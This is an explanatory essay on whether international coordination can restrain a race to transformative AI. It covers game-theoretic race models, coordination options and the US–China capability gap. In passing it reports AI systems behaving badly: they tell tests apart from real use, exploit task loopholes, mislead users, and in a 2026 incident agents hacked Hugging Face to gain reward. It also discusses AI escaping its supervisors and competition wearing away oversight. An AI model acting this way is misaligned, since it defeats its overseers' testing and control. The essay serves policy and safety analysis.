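# Can international coordination prevent an unrestrained race to transformative AI, and what can safety work achieve without it?

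## What is a free-for-all race, and what would coordination have to change?

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, are competing to build it, and both governments care a good deal about who gets there first. Many researchers worry that the competition leads developers to skimp on safety, and that a serious accident would harm far more people than just those who caused it. A growing literature of formal models, war games and policy proposals examines whether states could agree to limit the race, and how much safety researchers can achieve if they don't.

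Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, mostly uses AGI to mean a system that does valuable tasks at least as well as a person, across many fields and with some autonomy. An AGI would very probably be transformative, but a system could transform the economy without matching people at everything. Today's leading systems are general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

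Safety work is research, testing and safeguards meant to keep AI systems under control and doing what their developers intend. One part of it is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Checking before release whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is also safety work, though it doesn't change the model's goals. All of this has a safety cost, which is the speed, money or capability a developer gives up to make its system safer. That cost may be rising. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which has made reliable testing before release harder.

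A free-for-all race is competition in which no agreement or common rule limits how fast or how carelessly anyone develops AI. The real competition is a little more restrained. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions have started to turn such practices into law, though most remain voluntary. International coordination means any arrangement between states that changes how they develop AI, from an incident hotline to a verified pause.

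### The prize and the shared hazard

Two forces drive the problem, and they call for different remedies. One is the winner's advantage, meaning how much better it is to finish first than behind a rival. A company that finishes first might dominate its market, while a state might gain economic and military superiority, or at least the assurance that nobody else has it.

Nobody knows how much a state would gain by building AGI first. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would give no state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, nor a perfect defence against one. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the military advantage is limited. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they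 believe about a technology. A government that expects its rival's AI to be decisive will race, or even attack, whether or not that expectation is correct.

The other force is the shared hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that harms every competitor, whoever causes it. A developer that skips a month of testing gets all the time saved, but if the shortcut ends in disaster, its rivals and everyone else bear most of the loss. Economists call this an externality. The usual example is pollution, where a factory owner considers the smoke only to the extent that he has to breathe it himself. So a developer acting purely in its own interest will take more risk than is best for the competitors as a group, even if it has an accurate view of the danger.

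Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues volume, thinks that companies are already cutting corners under commercial pressure, and that the consequences will grow as systems become more capable. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, thinks the greater danger is a long period before AGI when states can't tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. Her argument depends heavily on transparency, but competitors under pressure have good reasons to hide what they can do. A fast race run in secret would involve the same cutting of corners and still leave states unable to judge their rivals' progress.

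### One race, two games

A small example with invented numbers shows how the prize for finishing first and the risk of disaster interact. Two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to race or hold back. Finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first, so the average value to each is 6. The chance of disaster is zero if neither races, 20% if one does, and 30% if both do. A disaster reduces each developer's payoff by the same fixed amount, whoever caused it.

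A's payoff is the expected prize minus the chance of disaster times the loss it would cause. The last two columns differ only in the size of that loss. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's expected prize | Chance of disaster | A's payoff if disaster costs 10 | A's payoff if disaster costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 6 | 0% | 6 | 6 |
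| Race | Hold back | 10 | 20% | 8 | 4 |
| Hold back | Race | 2 | 20% | 0 | −4 |
| Race | Race | 6 | 30% | 3 | −3 |

In the first case, the cost is 10. A does better by racing whether B holds back (8 rather than 6) or races (3 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If only A races, the extra danger lowers each side's expected payoff by 2, but A considers only its own loss.

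Mutual racing is the only equilibrium here, meaning the only set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side could go from 6 to 8 by defecting.

If the loss from disaster rises to 30 and nothing else changes, A prefers to hold back when B does (6 against 4), since winning is no longer worth a 20% chance of so large a loss. If B races, A still prefers to race (−3 against −4), because holding back alone would let B get ahead while removing only a third of the danger. The game now has two equilibria, one where both sides race and one where both hold back. Each side would hold back if it were sure the other would. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt or an assurance game.

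Let *D* be the loss from a disaster. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the probability that B will hold back is greater than 40/*D* − 1. This threshold is one third when *D* is 30, so quite modest confidence is enough, but it rises to about 82% when *D* is 22. If *D* is 20 or less, restraint is never the better choice, however confident A is. If *D* is above 40, A should hold back even if it is certain that B will race.

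This result assumes that the second racer adds less danger than the first. If the chance of disaster rose from 20% with one racer to 40% with two, there would be no trust game. Below a cost of 20 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and above it neither side would have any reason to race. The trust game arises when one careless developer is nearly enough to endanger everybody, so restraint by only one side adds little safety. Whether AI is like that is an open question. The table also allows only two choices and a single round, whereas formal race models let each side choose how much speed to trade for safety.

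What coordination has to change depends on which game the rivals are playing. In a trust game, changing what each side expects of the other may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, coordination has to change the payoffs. Reassurance achieves nothing there, because a developer that fully trusts its rival has the best opportunity to exploit it.

The rivals may also disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose A's leaders put the harm from a disaster at 10 and B's leaders put it at 30. A will race whatever B does. If B knows this, it will race too, even though it would prefer that both halt. One confident government can therefore force a worried one to race. Shared fear, however, can make states more willing to accept outside oversight. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, attributes governments' willingness to admit international nuclear inspectors to their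 strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and expects that states equally worried about AI would care less about guarding their sovereignty.

### Degrees of coordination

States might make several arrangements, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: an incident channel, shared testing standards, declared limits, verified limits, a verified pause and a joint project.

An incident channel lets governments tell each other about AI accidents, so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for an attack. It addresses only the shared hazard, and mostly the part that comes after something has gone wrong. It doesn't change the prize for reaching transformative AI first, which is one reason it is comparatively easy to agree on.

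Shared testing standards address more of the hazard, since each system has to pass certain checks before its developer may use or release it. They don't reduce the winner's advantage, but they remove one of its worst effects, because no competitor falls behind by taking precautions that all of them must take. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards, such as watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols, chiefly so that outsiders could tell military AI from civilian AI. They doubt that conventional arms control would work, because military and civilian AI are often functionally identical and inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

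With declared limits, each state announces a ceiling on what it will build, and nobody checks whether it complies. If the states keep their word, the hazard falls. But a declaration doesn't change the payoffs in the table. It can only raise A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. That might be enough for A to hold back too if the disaster cost is 30, but at a cost of 10, A would race even if it believed the declaration.

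Verified limits add verification, which lets each party to an agreement check that the others comply. Coordination now begins to shrink the prize, because a state that expects its rival to catch it early and respond has less to gain from cheating. Finke considers a cap, signed by the NATO countries and China, on the compute (chips, data centres and electricity) that anyone may use to train a model. Such a cap would slow development without stopping it, since better training data and algorithms would still improve the models trained under it. Finke also assumes, pessimistically, that signatories could not switch off one another's data centres, so the main penalty for a violation would be a damaged reputation. How much verification shrinks the prize therefore depends on what the cheated party can do in response.

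A verified pause temporarily halts all capability development. The hazard from new systems drops to almost nothing, though existing systems still carry risks. The pause only defers the prize, so every party will be thinking about where it will stand when development restarts. Negotiators would find little guidance on how to end a pause. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. Their drafters mainly dealt with withdrawal by a single state.

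In a joint project, the rivals build transformative AI together and share the results. This changes the prize most directly, because members no longer compete with one another. The hazard then depends on how careful the project is. Any capable state outside the project can still race against it.

### The race in late 2026

The leading developers are American. In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 65 points, on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also scored higher than the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, which had 47. The other main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Rankings shift quickly. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, fell from third in the world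 in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The most widely used estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. By this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The data seem to end in December 2025, and Epoch has no newer figure comparing the two countries overall.

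More recent estimates measure other things:

- Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, those whose trained parameters anyone can download, an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the comparison is not between countries.
- For cyber skills alone the lag is six to seven months, as measured by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model.
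- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December.
- The US standards agency NIST put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April, as Inc. Russia reported.

Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found that the gap in benchmark scores shrank from 15% earlier in 2026 to 3% after a DeepSeek release in September, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. A percentage gap in scores doesn't convert into months, and when the leading models all score highly, a small gap can reflect a long lag. Seven months remains a reasonable working estimate of the lag in general capability, give or take several months.

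The gap in compute is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. American officials have also tightened the rules for data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent capacity to Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware projects that these rules, together with stronger defences against copying from American models, could widen the capability gap to nine months.

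The two developers in the table were equals, but a developer with a lead can slow down somewhat and still arrive first. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues on this basis that the American lead over China sets the limit on pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability development so that safety work can keep up. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

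## Why might safety work have little influence without strong coordination?

A developer with a lead can spend some of it on safety. Several researchers doubt that this would change the outcome much, because the developers behind it would carry on as before. Pulled together from their separate writings, the argument runs like this:

1. The outcome depends on the least careful developer that reaches dangerous capability.
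2. A developer that pays for safety falls behind, and nobody can make the others adopt its methods.
3. Safety research needs more time than a race leaves.
4. Even controllable AI systems, each serving its owner, can compete their way to a bad outcome.

Therefore, extra safety work moves the odds of a good outcome only a little, and extra coordination moves them more.

The first two premises of this argument depend on each other. Careless rivals matter because nobody can make them careful. Each of the other two premises could support much of the argument on its own. If alignment research will take decades and the race will be over in five years, it makes no difference who would have adopted the results. And if competition between obedient AI systems is dangerous in itself, alignment could succeed at every company without preventing a disaster.

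### The least careful developer

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry about the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several parties can each take a risky step alone and disagree about how risky it is. The step happens as soon as one of them judges it safe, so the most optimistic party decides for everyone. If the step is building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a single developer's misjudgement could be a catastrophe for all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) conclude in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt by cautious developers alone would fail, since the rest would keep going.

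Suppose, for illustration, that five developers reach dangerous capability and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one developer halves its own risk to 5%, the overall risk falls only to about 38%. If all five do so, it falls to about 23%.

More generally, if developer *i* has risk *rᵢ*, the overall risk is 1 − (1 − *r₁*)(1 − *r₂*)…(1 − *rₙ*). When one developer cuts its own risk by one percentage point, the overall risk falls by one point times the chance that none of the others causes a disaster, so its precautions help less when its rivals are more dangerous. If four other developers each have a 10% risk, that chance is 66%, and the overall risk falls by about two thirds of a point. If they each have a 50% risk, the chance is 6%, and the overall risk falls by only about 0.06 points.

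The premise is stronger when risks are unequal. If four developers each have a 2% risk and a fifth has a 30% risk, the overall risk is about 35%. Eliminating the first four developers' risk would only lower the total to 30%, while halving the fifth's would lower it to about 22%.

The example also assumes that the disasters are independent. Developers use similar methods, so they may all fail for the same reason. Or perhaps only the first developer to finish matters, because it can then stop everyone else. The table compares these cases, again with five developers at 10% each.

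| How disasters happen | Overall risk at the start | One developer halves its risk | All five halve their risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's disaster is independent | 41% | 38% | 23% |
| One common flaw decides whether the methods fail | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Only the first to finish matters, and each is equally likely to be first | 10% | 9% | 5% |

The premise is literally true when developers share a flaw. The safer developer sometimes avoids the failure, but the others still fail. In all three cases, most of the possible benefit comes from rivals adopting the improvement.

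So a lot depends on how safety methods spread. The premise is a strong objection to safety work that a developer keeps private or that costs too much for others to copy, but a much weaker one to work that is public and cheap. In the independent case, if four of the five developers adopt a published method and the fifth refuses, the overall risk is about 27%, which is most of the way to the 23% that would result if all five adopted it.

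Rendall and colleagues see hope in every state's incentive to give away a solution to alignment, since no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Unlike these devices, which don't make a warhead more powerful, a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful to an army, so a government could hesitate to share it with a rival.

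Safety work could have more influence without strong coordination if careful developers could protect everyone else from a careless one. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, thinks this is possible. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, he suggests that several responsible companies could have their AI systems detect and counter rogue ones, and that the side with 90% of the resources usually wins. His wife co-founded Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in its success. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defence eventually wins, there may be a period when AI can break into critical systems that nobody has yet secured. The risk depends on what most developers do if defence is easy, but mostly on the worst developer if attack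 is much easier.

### Falling behind

Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so those prepared to abandon safety may get there first. Regulation can sometimes stop such a race within one country, but there is no world government to stop one between countries. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though that count is little guide to how many could afford to compete at the frontier now.

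A careful party could soon lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is close to the seven-month average gap that Epoch AI measured. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause on anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both estimates are rough, and they measure the time to reach today's frontier. Nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence.

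This premise would be false if safety required little sacrifice, or if customers, employees and regulators rewarded it enough to make up for the sacrifice. Karnofsky makes the best case for this in the 80,000 Hours interview, arguing that a developer can get large benefits for a very small "safety tax" if it chooses its measures well. He says a company at the frontier can then influence its competitors by developing measures practical enough for them to copy, by gaining a recruiting advantage from being more responsible, which pushes them to improve, and by using its access to powerful models to find and publish evidence about the dangers. One of his examples is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden answers.

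Anthropic's position at the top of the late-2026 rankings is some evidence that its safety work hasn't made it fall behind so far. But the evidence covers only the precautions Anthropic has taken, and doesn't show that a company could stay in front while waiting a year for alignment researchers to finish their work. The premise that safety measures make a company fall behind looks weak for measures that take little time or effort and fairly strong for those that take a lot.

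Karnofsky also argues that the race isn't mainly a coordination problem, because many developers don't want to slow down. He thinks they don't believe in the risks or are willing to take them. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries left the industry. In the two-player example earlier, such developers would give little weight to disaster and race whatever their rivals did.

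If he is right, developers may not stop even if they trust one another. But that doesn't weaken the premise, since a developer who sees no danger has even less reason to pay for expensive precautions. Karnofsky accepts part of the argument's conclusion. He told 80,000 Hours that he sees no way to get risk really low without government policy, and that high assurance would require everyone to follow the same rules.

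### Too little time

Scher and colleagues argue that safety research is too slow, pointing to easier problems that remain unsolved. Developers still can't stop users from crafting inputs that get around a model's restrictions. Models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and mislead their users, although developers try to prevent it. No one can give a model a particular goal by editing its parameters, because researchers understand too little about how those parameters produce its behaviour. The hardest problems may not appear until AI is so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake.

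That assessment dates from late 2025, but later events don't suggest it was too pessimistic. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They add that a race worsens the shortage of time by taking money and staff away from safety research, encouraging secrecy and making it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

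How much time coordination would add depends on how strong it is. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by political will:

- With strong international cooperation, safety researchers would have about ten years.
- If the US government secured a lead for the purpose, they would have one to three years.
- If a leading company spent its own lead on safety, they would have two to nine months.
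- With almost no support from management, a small team inside a company would do what it could with limited compute.

These are one researcher's planning assumptions, but they suggest that a shortage of time favours coordination only when the safety work would take longer than a race allows but no longer than an agreement could last. If making AI safe takes six months, a leading company might manage it without a treaty. If it takes five years, only international cooperation leaves enough time. If it takes thirty, even a ten-year agreement is too short. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that could last for decades.

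The most important objection is that AI could do the safety research. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that even a few months with AI of roughly human ability could produce millions of person-years of work, some of it on alignment. He thinks such systems might be somewhat misaligned without all seeking power, and he expects relatively simple measures to be enough to get useful work out of them.

Scher and colleagues think this would be an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. The plan also requires systems that are already aligned, or that do good work under control despite being misaligned, and both seem unlikely to them.

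The disagreement is about whether there will be a period when AI can do alignment research well but can't yet escape its supervisors, and how long it will last. A million AI researchers could generate ideas very quickly, but some experiments can't start until others finish, and people would have to check the results at human speed. If the period lasts years, the premise that safety work would have little influence without strong coordination is probably false. If it lasts only weeks, millions of person-years of AI research may achieve much less than that much labor normally would.

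### Obedient systems in competition

Even if alignment succeeds and every AI system does what its owner wants, humanity might still die out. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story in which this happens although no single person, company or machine is responsible.

In the story, companies begin using software that automates management. Those that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all adopt it. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and gradually form an economy that can run without people. Countries with loose regulations attract these companies and prosper, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. For a long time, people enjoy cheap goods. By the time they realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Machines then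 use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need but machines don't.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of losing their role to digital currencies. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more remains. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not stop it. Rendall and colleagues similarly worry that governments will want AI that serves their own interests, and that systems that give less priority to gaining power may lose influence to those that give it more.

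An obvious objection is that an AI that really served a company's shareholders would know they need water to drink. It could warn them and negotiate with other companies' systems to prevent the shortage. So the story may involve ordinary alignment failures that are not mentioned in the description.

Competition could weaken oversight even if every AI system obeys. A board might at first review its automated chief executive's decisions every week. The reviews slow the company down, so the board cuts them back. The chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because every rival board is doing the same. Each board's choice makes sense given what the others do, although all the boards would prefer to keep the reviews.

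This premise would be false if careful companies could keep people in charge and still compete. It would also be false if AI made bargaining much easier, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. Of the four premises, this one has the least evidence, since it relies mostly on a plausible story. Critch considers both better-aligned systems and weaker competitive pressure valuable and arguably necessary, so he doesn't use the premise to dismiss alignment.

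### Little influence, no influence and harm

In the independent five-developer case, one developer's safety work cut a 41% risk of worldwide disaster by three percentage points. That reduction is small compared with the risk that remains, but it would still be an extraordinary achievement for one company.

Claiming that safety work would have no influence, rather than little, requires much stronger assumptions. In the table, it holds only when all the developers share one flaw and the others refuse to fix it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI and Rendall and colleagues don't make that claim. The MIRI team wants alignment research to continue while an agreement is in force, and Rendall and colleagues recommend that states pursue it even on their own.

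Some advocates of regulation argue that safety research without regulation raises the risk. They reason that when researchers show a new safeguard is necessary, careful companies adopt it and slow down, while reckless companies ignore it. The reckless companies then attract more investment, and their better models help them improve even faster. Eventually a reckless company leads the field, which might not have happened if the researchers had found nothing.

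In theory, a new safeguard can raise the overall risk of disaster. Suppose the risk depends only on which developer finishes first. A careful company has a 40% chance of finishing first and would then carry a 5% risk of disaster, while any other winner would carry a 10% risk. The overall risk is 8%. A new safeguard then halves the careful company's risk to 2.5%, but delays the company so much that its chance of finishing first falls to 10%. The overall risk rises to about 9.3%. With these numbers, the safeguard raises the overall risk if it reduces the company's chance of finishing first to below about 27%.

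But the argument assumes that safety research mainly produces new burdens. Researchers also find cheaper ways to take precautions that careful companies already take, which would help those companies keep up with competitors. The argument is strongest for expensive safeguards that only some companies adopt, and common rules would remove that problem by requiring every company to adopt them.

Safety research could also do harm by helping the wrong people. Some safety researchers argue that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and for what. An AI that follows instructions faithfully will also follow them for someone building a dangerous system. Tools for understanding how a model works internally help its developers improve it, and may speed up the race. On this view, researchers need a social model, an explicit account of who will receive their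 results and how they will use them. Safety research isn't necessarily harmful on the whole, but a technical success alone can't establish that the world has become safer.

The second half of the conclusion, that extra coordination changes the odds more, doesn't follow from the four premises. They cover how much an agreement might achieve, but not how much anyone can do to bring one about. Suppose an agreement would cut the overall risk from 41% to 10%. A campaign that raises the chance of that agreement by one percentage point then reduces the expected risk by about 0.3 points, roughly a tenth of what one developer achieved by halving its own risk. To match that developer, the campaign would have to raise the chance by about 11 points. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist.

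Safety research and work on coordination can also make each other more valuable, so the choice between them is less stark than the argument suggests. Evidence of danger found by safety researchers may persuade governments to negotiate. An agreement gives researchers time, but this only helps if they keep working. Scher and colleagues list a strong alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years as one possible condition for lifting their proposed restrictions. The world could not meet that condition if safety research stopped during the halt.

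## How is a race modelled as one choice between speed and safety?

In the simplest models of an AI race, each competitor makes only one decision. Before the race starts, it picks a level of safety that it can't change later, knowing that a lower level will make it faster. The models show when competitors would cut corners on safety even though all of them would prefer a careful race.

### Buying speed with risk

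*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that much of the later work extends. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

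A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the advantage of winning over losing to a rival, as a fraction of the harm a disaster would do.

Suppose two teams, A and B, know each other's capabilities. A has a capability of 1.4, B has 1.0, and enmity is 0.8. If both take every precaution, A wins safely, and the payoffs are 1 for A and 0.2 for B. But B could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.6, which would raise its payoff to almost 0.6. A would then cut its own safety slightly to get back in front, B would cut further, and so on.

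The cuts stop when B no longer gains from another one. Let Δ be A's lead in capability. If A's safety is *s*, B must go down to *s* − Δ to win, which would give it a payoff of *s* − Δ. Losing would give it (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when

*s* = Δ/*e*

and A takes every precaution if Δ is at least as large as *e*. In the example, A's safety is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A still wins, but there is now a 50% chance of disaster, and both payoffs are half what they would have been in a careful race.

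The winner can choose more safety if its lead is larger or enmity is lower. If enmity fell to 0.4, the risk would disappear. If A's lead shrank to 0.2 instead, the risk would rise to 75%.

One way to lower enmity is to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose A and B each pledge 60% of their profits, and value donated profits 80% as much as profits they keep. Effective enmity falls from 0.8 to about 0.36, which is less than A's lead, so A takes every precaution. A's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.88 and B's from 0.1 to 0.56. The promise is hard to believe, however, because a company that had won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore a court.

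Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before anyone knows who is ahead. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than recklessness. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
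|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With a maximum capability of 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

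Surprisingly, the risk is higher when teams know their own capability than when they don't. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it is more reluctant to do so. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other assumptions. With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42% if capabilities are public and 56% if they are private.

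I wouldn't put any weight on the percentages themselves.

The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and that total safety reduces every team's capability by exactly one unit. The direction of each effect is therefore more informative than its size.

### Luck and secrecy

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the outcome partly a matter of chance. If two states have scores *k₁* and *k₂*, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k₁* − *k₂*))), where *m* is the race's decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 60% of the time when *m* is 2 and 98% of the time when *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety can almost guarantee victory.

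Luck also changes how knowing rivals' capabilities affects safety. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut corners to get ahead. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, a public demonstration by a close rival, also made the United States speed up. These cases fit the model, but the researchers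 chose them as illustrations, and the cases mostly show how fast states built things, not how much risk of disaster they accepted.

Sarah Kreps argues that a more transparent AI race would be safer. Given this result, she is more likely to be right if luck plays a large part or one side is clearly ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness, meaning that luck matters little, when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. If developers can reach transformative AI just by enlarging today's systems, openness between close rivals might make them more reckless.

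They also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters, since a losing project may still run dangerous tests during the race. Each state then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the safety it wants, because the rest depends on its rival. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more.

### More companies, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

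They also find a critical number of companies above which all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. As an invented example, suppose AGI has a 60% chance of going well, which gives its developer a payoff of 5, and a 40% chance of causing a disaster, which gives everyone a payoff of −10. A company that could prevent AGI by staying out would do so, because building it has an expected payoff of 3 − 4 = −1. But if four others will build it anyway at the same risk, staying out has an expected payoff of −4. Joining them raises that to −3.4, because the company then has a one-in-five chance of being the developer. A chief executive can therefore sincerely warn that AGI is too dangerous and still try to build it.

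This reasoning depends on the extra company adding little danger, because a company whose entry would substantially raise the risk has a selfish reason to stay out.

The critical number also affects what governments should do about resources such as compute. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI forward. But UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that when there are few companies, extra resources may make the outcome safer, because developers can spend more on safety as well as on capabilities. A tax on compute could therefore make the outcome less safe in that case. The researchers see more promise in limiting the number of competitors, and in a cautious public project that would encourage private companies to slow down.

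One company can also help by committing to move more slowly. In this model, its rivals slow down too if they believe the commitment. This is more hopeful than the argument that careful developers fall behind.

### Strategies that spread by imitation

People who run companies may just copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who meet in two-player races and tend to imitate those with higher payoffs. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's last move.

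Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones, where *s* now means speed, but they lose everything with probability *p*. Consider a short race, where the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it and get there sooner, but may lose it. Everyone does better in a population of safe developers if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

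But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so recklessness can spread even where it makes everybody worse off. Safe behaviour spreads more readily than unsafe behaviour only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If developing unsafely makes developers 50% faster, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group, and it spreads. Above 78%, safe development is better for them and spreads by itself. Between the two, developers would be better off if they were all safe, but they imitate the unsafe ones, so this is the only zone where regulation needs to change their behaviour. With more than two developers in each race, this middle zone grows and the zone where safety spreads by itself disappears.

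In the main version of the model, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. When the competitors share the damage instead, Han and colleagues find the same thresholds for short races. But their measure of welfare covers only the competitors, so a risk that looks acceptable in the model could still be unacceptable to everyone else.

In a longer race, income earned before the prize counts for more, and safe strategies tend to take over. Regulation can then do harm by discouraging risks that would have been worth taking. This conclusion may hold for ordinary AI products, but it is much less convincing when a failure could be irreversible.

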